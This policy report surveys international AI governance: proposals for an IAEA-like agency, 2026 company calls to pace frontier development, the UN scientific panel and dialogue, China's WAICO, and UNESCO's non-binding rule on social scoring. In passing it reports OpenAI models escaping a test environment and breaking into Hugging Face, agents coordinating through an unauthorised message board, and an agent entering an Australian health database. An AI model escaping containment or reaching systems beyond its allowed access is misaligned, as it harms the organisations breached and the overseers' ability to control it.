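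The penalties range from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities in any country trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. After those strikes the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, so they are a poor model for an agreement that depends on inspectors. Attacking data centres in China or the United States would risk nuclear war.

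Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign anything like this, and that it would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these losses and risks, so their case depends heavily on whether that figure is roughly right. Their case for including China is easier to accept. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

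### What the companies asked for in 2026

At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Sam Altman repeated OpenAI's 2023 call for an IAEA-like body. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he expected the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, and stressed that the body would have to react quickly.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave more detail in May, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The United States would lead the body and China could be a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). One way to create it would be to link the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. White House officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

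In June the companies began to talk about slowing down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far the company had automated its own work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic warned that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. It also worried that AI that designed its own successors might improve faster than people could control it.

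Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) adds that the company wanted any slowdown to be coordinated and verifiable, and that it planned talks with policymakers and other developers. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* welcomes the company's warning but argues that it understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

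Four days after Anthropic's proposal, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the same post lists building an automated AI researcher, which would speed up that development, as one of the company's three main goals.

Competition may explain the contradiction. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that slowing down would be safer but that they could not do it alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes the concern that duties to shareholders would then outweigh safety.

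The plan changed again at the G7 summit of large democracies in Évian, France, on 17 June. Lehane had suggested including China five weeks earlier, but Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes him describing a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards. He hoped the forum would help secure those countries' continued access to frontier models.

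Altman set out his version in the Financial Times in early July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". It could also oversee developers and guard against unsafe racing. Altman again named the IAEA as a model, along with aviation safety and financial standards.

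His competitors modeled their proposals on American institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, just as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

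On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the following day, including Amodei and Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the website Hugging Face.

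By September, OpenAI was focusing on binding American rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also wanted compatible international standards for measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose an agency to apply them.

### A club or an agency for everyone?

Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Altman's forum would offer access to a technology in return for accepting rules. But NPT members have a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, and even small countries can win a seat on the IAEA's Board. A forum that grants access to AI models is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on conditions for their sales.

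| Proposal | Members | Main powers | Leverage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for comparison | Almost any state | Accounts for nuclear material and inspects it | Access to nuclear trade | Report to the Security Council |
| Certification of countries (2023) | Any state, perhaps a few at first | Sets minimum standards and checks countries against them | Trade in goods and chips | Loss of certificate and markets |
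| Four linked institutions (2024) | Probably American allies first | Monitors national rules, later inspects data centres | Advanced chips | No chip imports |
| Agency that licenses nobody (2026) | A coalition, growing over time | Gathers evidence and supports common tests | Expertise and legitimacy | None described |
| Halt to superintelligence (2025) | United States and China in charge, others join | Limits training and research, monitors chips | Access to chips and permitted AI | Sanctions, sabotage, military force |
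| US-led forum (2026) | Countries and companies that follow its rules | Sets standards and assesses risks | Access to frontier models | Loss of access |

A company can switch off an AI model within hours if it runs the model in its own data centres, whereas a country keeps a nuclear reactor even after a quarrel with the seller. In June 2026, an American order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the company took weeks to restore one of them. Members of a US-led club would be exposed to such decisions without having a vote on them.

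The penalty would also fall mainly on customers. Cutting off a foreign government would not restrain a California developer training a dangerous model. Altman wants the forum to govern developers too, but SiliconANGLE calls enforcement "the open question". China has its own frontier developers, and many countries can download Chinese models, so the threat of a cutoff would have the least effect where the Americans most needed it to work.

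Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to take up the companies' proposal, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. It calls a voluntary standard "only a suggestion". Its main example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which reduces their access to finance.

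This example supports both sides of the argument about membership. A small club wrote effective rules, and the blacklist gave other countries a strong reason to follow them, but many of those countries had no say in them. Chesterman and Hall fear the same outcome for AI, with most states importing rules and technology designed elsewhere. They criticise Altman for leaving out the UN, where every country has a seat. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the UN brought together all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

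A club could also end up serving the companies that proposed it. Axios points out that the largest developers already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Company staff also helped write some of the scholarly designs. Ho and colleagues' paper had eleven authors, four of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and Trager and colleagues' paper had twelve, two of whom worked at Microsoft. Regulators need such people's knowledge, but their involvement is a good reason to give outsiders real power over the standards.

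A club is probably the better way to start on testing methods and incident reports, because a few willing countries can do useful work without waiting for 193 governments. Sharing benefits fairly requires much wider membership. Slowing frontier development requires China's participation, because American developers are unlikely to hold back for long while Chinese competitors catch up. In June, the companies asked for the ability to slow down, and by the end of that month they were promoting a forum of democracies.

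## What have governments set up, and what have they refused?

No international body can inspect an AI developer. Since 2024 governments have created a scientific panel, a yearly conference and, on paper, a new organisation in Shanghai. None of these has powers close to those of the IAEA, which can demand information from a state about its nuclear material, send inspectors to check it, find the state in breach, and refer the case to the UN Security Council.

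Governments have not yet granted an AI body even the first of the four powers. Such a body wouldn't need all four at the start, since the IAEA's own inspections started small.

### What the UN's advisers recommended

Guterres said that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, and four months later he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its members served in a personal capacity, and none had to endorse every point in their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report did not recommend an agency. It said that governments might later need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, and it left governments to judge when that had happened.

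*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, describes two of the lighter arrangements the advisory body recommended. One was a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. The other was a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work and move towards a multilateral framework. Less than two years later, Chesterman and Hall, who had both been involved in the advisory body, were calling for an agency after all.

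UN members committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that they adopted in September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly approved the terms for both by consensus in resolution 79/325, which excludes military AI.

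### A panel that studies but does not investigate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from candidates in about 140 countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair it. The United States let the resolution creating the panel pass in 2025, but voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The UN General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

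The panel assesses existing research but cannot require a company or government to hand over anything. According to Brookings, the panel estimated in its first report, in July 2026, that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, capacity would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel can publish shorter briefs in between, which probably matters more than it would for a climate panel.

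The panel's experts also described a dilemma. Policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio and Ressa nevertheless declined to recommend policies, because they thought that would politicise the panel's work. This seems right for a body whose findings both Washington and Beijing should be able to use, but governments must still decide whether to act before the evidence is clear.

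The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how the panel, in a September 2026 brief, examined July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This came closer to the work of an inspectorate, but the panel has no right to see OpenAI's logs or question its staff. After a comparable nuclear incident, the IAEA could ask the state for records and, if it suspected a breach of safeguards, send inspectors.

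### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Governments as a group ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and would like better access to the technology, so an agency that offered only inspections would give them little reason to join. The founders of the IAEA dealt with this problem by promising help with civilian nuclear technology.

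Brookings also reports a discussion among AI policy specialists later that month, under rules that kept the speakers anonymous. Several took a fairly positive view of the Geneva talks, and more than one saw them as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. They also thought it odd that the General Assembly had given the panel a three-year mandate but authorised only one more meeting of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

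The AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body launched that month, brings together heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. It has about 44 members, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This work is worthwhile, but it doesn't involve controlling frontier AI.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has gone further than the UN by setting up an international organisation dedicated to AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance.

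The founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia. More countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Iran, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation will not seek inspections, unlike the IAEA, whose most serious open case is Iran.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes:

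- making human-centred AI available to everyone
- expanding cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- narrowing the gap in access between countries
- dealing jointly with the risks of AI

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO will match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It will also coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, and cooperate with the UN and other organisations. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO demand reports from a member, inspect a data centre or judge whether a member has broken a rule.

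WAICO's planned role looks like half of the IAEA's. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology and checks how states use it, while WAICO would only promote AI. The IAEA's early work was also mostly promotion, but its Statute gave it the legal power to inspect from the beginning, years before many states let it use that power widely. WAICO's members would probably have to amend their agreement before it could inspect how they use AI.

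#### How WAICO would vote

WAICO will have two main organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can pass a decision. The table shows the fewest votes needed when the Council has the minimum quorum and every member present votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed |
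|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras says 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%. He also warns that a single member could carry a decision in an organisation of three. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, assuming that WAICO follows the usual UN practice of not counting abstentions as votes. On the same assumption, ten votes would be enough in an organisation of 38 if 26 members attended and 11 abstained.

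Magliveras mentions no veto, so China could formally lose a vote. But the other members will presumably be reluctant to outvote it, because China devised the organisation, will host it and has far more AI to offer than any of them.

The three-member case matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: more countries welcome to join WAICO*, Xinhua, in Chinese). WAICO therefore still needed ratifications from two of the other 37 founders, which should not be hard to get. Magliveras worries more that few others will follow after that, and that a supposedly worldwide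 organisation could end up as an arrangement between China and a couple of partners.

#### Money and the way out

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and, if the Council approves, accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. Donations must not distort the organisation's purposes. This is a sensible way to fund a body that runs training courses, but a bad way to fund an inspectorate, which might depend on the companies it was meant to check.

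A member must give a year's written notice to leave WAICO. The NPT, which North Korea abandoned, requires only three months. But WAICO places few demands on its members, so a government gains little by leaving.

#### Who benefits?

*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, collects three experts' views. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as part of a Chinese effort to build institutions parallel to existing ones. He argues that China wants to normalise "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital affairs, largely free of international human rights law. An organisation built on that principle would be unlikely to provide inspectors or ban social scoring.

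Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks it may be a mistake to treat WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms. It looks to her like a way to bring together things China already does with individual countries, such as training officials and supplying technology. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. Some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so she thinks WAICO could make widely used models safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing.

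Blablová's reading fits the agreement better, because most of WAICO's listed functions concern supply, skills and cooperation. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful for now. Magliveras goes further than either, suggesting that WAICO might one day adopt binding rules that the UN would find hard to ignore. The agreement does cover coordinating rules, but the Council first seeks consensus among 38 very different governments, so it is unlikely to impose strict rules on them.

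### Where the powers are

| Body | Demand information | Inspect | Find a breach | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes, under safeguards agreements | Yes | Yes, by vote of its Board | Refers the case to the Security Council |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | No | Publishes its findings |
| Global Dialogue | No | No | No | Meets again in 2027 |
| WAICO | Not among its functions | Not among its functions | Not among its functions | None described |
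| UN Security Council | Yes, unless vetoed | Yes, unless vetoed | Yes, unless vetoed | Can impose sanctions |

The Security Council could order AI inspections without a new treaty, because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 1991 it gave inspectors in Iraq far wider powers than the IAEA had. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the 2004 rules suited all five permanent members. Most AI inspections would have to take place in the United States and China, and either country could veto them.

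For now, the people with the best access to unreleased models work for national governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. As Brookings points out, it also doesn't mention testing, and it gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and only a consultative role to the institute that houses the Center.

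### What the United States refuses

In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS, the United States was the only country to object.

CSIS traces the refusal to three beliefs in the Trump administration. Officials expect international rules to slow down American companies and reflect values they dislike. They think China has growing influence over the bodies that would write them. They also doubt that the danger is large enough to need worldwide rules. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". An AI agency would exist mainly to prevent catastrophe, so a government that doubts the danger is that large has no reason to bargain over the agency's design.

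The United States has supported international agreements on AI in the past. During Trump's first term, it endorsed a set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Under President Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and led a General Assembly resolution on AI. A later president could reverse the current refusal, as Trump reversed Biden's approach. But a future American commitment to an AI treaty might not last either, since the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president.

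The Trump administration also does not object to international arrangements that it leads. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure the supply of chips, AI and critical minerals. By the end of June 2026 the partnership had 24 signatories, including the European Union. Kazakhstan joined that month and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, so at least one government considers the two compatible.

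One Pax Silica project could be useful to an AI agency, although its aim is to speed up trusted shipments. The State Department is offering money for a platform that would record the origin and movement of chips and other goods, and connect with the systems that customs officers and ports already use. It will start with a pilot in Panama. Inspectors would need much the same records to keep a register of advanced chips, but it is unclear whether China would trust a register built by the United States.

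### What China supports

China's position at the UN sounds like the opposite. In 2025 it backed a global framework with the UN at the centre and warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS interprets as a reference to American export controls.

China has good reasons for this besides concern about AI. CSIS argues that the UN gives China a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence, particularly while the United States stays away. Rules that need broad consensus would also be hard to use against China.

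China's support for global governance is weak evidence that it would accept foreign inspectors, because the organisation it proposed had no inspection powers. China may have left them out because they would have frightened off many of the governments it wanted to attract. But the United States and China are closer on inspection than their speeches suggest. The United States openly refuses a global authority, and the kind of governance China supports has so far not required it to open its data centres to inspectors.

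Guterres has tried to fit WAICO into the UN's efforts. He attended the signing, and the next day called it a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. That objection counts against the American-led forum Altman had proposed earlier in the month, and also against WAICO, which one country designed.

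### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The foreign minister of France, which held the presidency that month, chaired the meeting. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

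The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI safety belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they can use for harm. This argument is sound for misuse, and it resembles the reasoning behind the Council's 2004 rules on terrorists. It covers loss of control less well, unless the Council accepts that a runaway system could itself threaten peace.

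According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two leading AI powers "answered from opposite positions". Kratsios said governments must not let their talks about AI "drift toward global governance". This was slightly milder than his speech a year earlier because it left room for dialogue. But he also made clear to other governments that the United States would resist any attempt to turn the talks into an authority.

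Interest among other governments has grown quickly. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. These governments could found an agency without either power, agree on common tests and share incident reports, but they could not give its inspectors access to an American or Chinese laboratory.

### A smaller deal between the two powers

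Also in September, the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal, made outside the UN, is the only one of these arrangements based on an agreement between the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

Governments that would not accept each other's inspectors have cooperated on nuclear accidents several times. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders. Such arrangements give both sides useful early warning without requiring either to reveal how its technology works.

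AI incidents would be harder to report than nuclear accidents in one way, because if an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's own network, perhaps only that company will know. Radiation drifts across borders, which is how Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union admitted to it. A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, so any deal on reporting them depends on how much companies have to report at home. Such a deal would also give neither side a way to check that the other had reported everything.

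### What Guterres asked for in November

On 24 November 2026, Guterres returned to the Security Council with a more detailed request than in 2023. He wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and matching safeguards. He also asked them to work towards a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account.

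"Oversight" could mean inspectors or a committee that reads what companies choose to publish. The wording is probably vague on purpose, because the United States had rejected anything firmer two months earlier.

Common testing methods are the most promising item on his list. The specialists in the July discussion broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the government institutes, and a Chinese state research academy had launched an initiative that month to pool testing resources internationally. A government can accept a shared test without letting anyone into its laboratories, and an inspectorate would need such tests anyway.

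Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, almost five months before the Dialogue's second session, so he will not be the one to pursue any of this. The General Assembly has not authorised any sessions after the second.

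## What does UNESCO's Recommendation say about social scoring, and whom does it bind?

Governments adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The document has 141 paragraphs and mentions social scoring in only one sentence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

### The sentence and its paragraph

The rule closes paragraph 26, under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm". In the same paragraph, UNESCO sets three conditions for anyone who wants to use AI:

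1. The method should be appropriate and proportional to a legitimate aim.
2. It should not infringe the Recommendation's basic values, and its use must not violate human rights.
3. It should suit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis.

UNESCO's Recommendation says a human should make the final decision when it could be a matter of life and death or hard to reverse. The rule on social scoring comes next and begins with "In particular".

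The more sensible reading of this sentence is that social scoring and mass surveillance always fail the three conditions. A government could not then defend its scheme as proportionate, and would have to argue that it was not social scoring. The words "in particular" are awkward because, taken literally, they make scoring one more kind of decision that needs human approval. A city could then keep its points scheme as long as an official signed off each penalty, but the sentence contains no such exception.

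It could easily argue this, because UNESCO's members did not define social scoring. Paragraph 26 leaves unclear whether the term covers a bank's credit score, a public list of people who ignore court orders, or a rating that affects only one service. (The European Union later defined it in its AI Act.) The word "purposes" leaves another gap, because an agency that combines residents' records to catch benefit cheats can say that its purpose is to prevent fraud, even if people with bad ratings lose other services as a result.

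The rule also applies only to AI. UNESCO describes AI broadly, as systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and includes software that reasons from fixed rules. But even by this description, a clerk who deducts points in a spreadsheet is probably not using AI. The rule does cover scoring by anyone. The Recommendation is addressed to governments but also offers ethical guidance to companies, so a private firm that rated people's conduct could not claim that the rule applied only to states.

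### Other paragraphs that would affect a scoring scheme

Several other paragraphs would restrict scoring without naming it.

| Paragraph | What should happen | What it would mean for a scoring scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Governments limit human rights only with a lawful basis, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate | Officials could not impose penalties without a legal basis |
| 20 | AI does not restrict people's lifestyles, beliefs or opinions | No lost points for attending a protest |
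| 38 | People learn when AI has informed a decision, can get the reasons, and can ask a member of staff to correct it | No secret scores |
| 57 | Public authorities assess their AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate human rights obligations | The authority would have to stop the scheme itself |
| 62 | Oversight bodies monitor AI in areas such as policing, welfare and employment | Someone outside the agency would look at the results |

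Paragraph 57 is probably the most useful of these, because it relies on human rights law that already binds many states. Paragraph 141 confirms that nothing in the Recommendation replaces those obligations. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the treaty is least useful in the country most people associate with social scoring.

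A government could also follow some of these paragraphs while ignoring paragraph 26. It could publish its scoring rules, explain each deduction and run an appeals office. Residents would still be scored, though they would be better off than under a secret system.

### How social scoring got into the text

Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first version in the spring of 2020 and revised it after a consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, did not mention social scoring. Its paragraph 26 ended with the rule on life-and-death decisions and asked people to justify only their choice of AI method, whereas the adopted version asks them to justify using AI at all.

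Forty-eight member states sent comments, and UNESCO's staff revised the draft early in 2021. Government experts then met online from 26 to 30 April but got through only a small part of it. On the last day, the campaign group Global Partners Digital published its assessment, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). The assessment objected that the draft required a human decision only in matters of life and death, and quoted the old wording. It did not mention scoring.

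Most of the bargaining happened between the April meeting and a second one in June. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on paragraphs 26 to 134 and discussed over 300 amendments. By 25 June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contained the sentence on scoring in the exact wording the General Conference adopted five months later. In an August post, its second under the same title, GPD welcomed the sentence as an addition.

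The sentence therefore probably entered the text between late April and late June 2021. The idea may have come from the EU. On 21 April, five days before the first meeting, the European Commission had proposed an AI Act that would ban social scoring by public authorities. GPD noted that the new wording brought UNESCO into line with the EU's efforts, but the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, did not record who proposed the sentence.

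She did not record any objection to it either. This is informative because delegations asked her to record their objections to many other things. Russia disliked the phrase "gender diversity". Russia and Iran said that protection for whistle-blowers would be meaningless under their laws. Singapore worried about having to share computer code, and Japan did not want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI. Her report does not mention China. It seems more likely that some governments expected an undefined term in a voluntary text to cause them no trouble than that all of them sincerely opposed social scoring.

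The negotiators were able to keep strong wording because nobody would have to follow it. Russia asked to insert the words "on a voluntary basis" into the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought the words unnecessary but accepted them. When Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to national law, a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was not binding anyway. In the final debate, on the role of businesses, delegates again agreed not to weaken the wording too much, since it was voluntary. Some governments would presumably fight much harder over the same wording in a treaty.

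Paragraph 65 lets governments take local culture and religion into account, as long as human rights keep their "precedence". Iran and Russia tried to remove the reference to precedence, but the other delegations kept it. Removing it would have made it easier to defend a scoring scheme as a matter of local values. However, the negotiators did remove some of the language of rights. In the 2020 draft, people had "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was being used to make a decision. In the adopted text, they "should be fully informed". The adopted text also sets out a more detailed procedure for getting reasons and corrections, but no longer as a right.

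### Did UNESCO ban social scoring?

UNESCO's press release, republished as India Education Diary's *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, announced that the Recommendation "explicitly bans" the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Journalists repeated the claim. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* used almost the same words, although it also said that the policy was non-binding.

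"Explicitly" is fair, because the sentence names the practice and makes no exceptions, but "bans" is misleading, because a ban normally creates an obligation and "should" does not. The drafters knew the difference. In the same paragraph, they wrote that the use of AI "must not" violate human rights but "should not" extend to social scoring. Between 2020 and 2021 they also softened paragraph 135, changing "must" to "should" where it calls on states and everyone else to respect the principles.

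GPD more accurately describes the Recommendation as calling for a prohibition. The General Conference recommended that states take "whatever legislative or other measures may be required" to put the principles into effect, so a government that took the text seriously would pass its own law against scoring, and that law, rather than the Recommendation, would impose the ban.

The sentence still has some political value, mainly because all 193 UNESCO members, including China, adopted the text (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*). China had never before signed up to an international organisation's principles against AI mass surveillance, according to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), which summarises a Politico report. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official responsible for the text, did not comment when asked about China.

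Because China supported the Recommendation, its officials cannot easily dismiss objections to social scoring as a Western idea, though they can still say that China's social credit system is not social scoring. Campaigners elsewhere can also quote the text to their own governments. The German group AlgorithmWatch did so within about a week of the adoption, complaining in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) that the EU's draft AI Act lacked comparable language on mass surveillance.

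### What members are obliged to do

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) allows UNESCO's General Conference to adopt a recommendation or a convention. Under it, each member has one vote, and only members present and voting count towards the majority.

| | Recommendation | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Majority needed | More than half | Two-thirds |
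| Votes needed if all 193 members of 2021 voted | 97 | 129 |
| Members must submit it to their national authorities | Within a year | Within a year |
| Members must report on what they have done | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to follow its rules | Nobody | States that ratify it |

UNESCO's members had asked for a recommendation from the start, in 2019. They could easily have found enough votes for a convention in 2021, since nobody opposed the text, but the negotiations suggest that a binding version would not have passed unanimously. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* quotes the organization's definition of a recommendation as an instrument in which the General Conference sets out principles and "invites" members to act on them.

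The duties to submit and to report do bind members, because UNESCO's Constitution is a treaty. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so each government had until 24 November 2022 to submit the Recommendation to the national authorities that could act on it, such as a parliament or a ministry. Those authorities did not have to act, but the government must then report periodically on any action it has taken. The General Conference considers the reports or a summary of them.

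A member can therefore run a social scoring scheme without breaking any obligation to UNESCO. It would break one by failing to report, but it could comply by reporting that it had taken no action. UNESCO has few ways to punish a member for either the scheme or the failure to report. A member that falls far enough behind on its contributions can lose its vote, as the United States did in 2013, but ignoring a recommendation carries no such penalty.

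The Constitution also forbids UNESCO to intervene in matters "essentially within" the "domestic jurisdiction" of its member states. A government could cite this clause if UNESCO tried to investigate that government's rating of its residents. Human rights lawyers would answer that governments made human rights an international matter by signing treaties on them. But UNESCO's staff would need unusual backing from member states to press that argument, and unlike IAEA inspectors, they have no right of entry.

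### How UNESCO follows up

UNESCO's main work on the Recommendation has been to help governments that want to apply it. In 2023 it published the two tools that the Recommendation had called for it to develop.

The Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government judge how well prepared it is to apply the Recommendation in areas such as law, education, the economy, infrastructure and culture. Several dozen countries had begun an assessment by the mid-2020s. A public agency or company uses the Ethical Impact Assessment to identify the likely benefits and harms of an individual AI system, including effects on human rights, and to plan how to prevent the harms.

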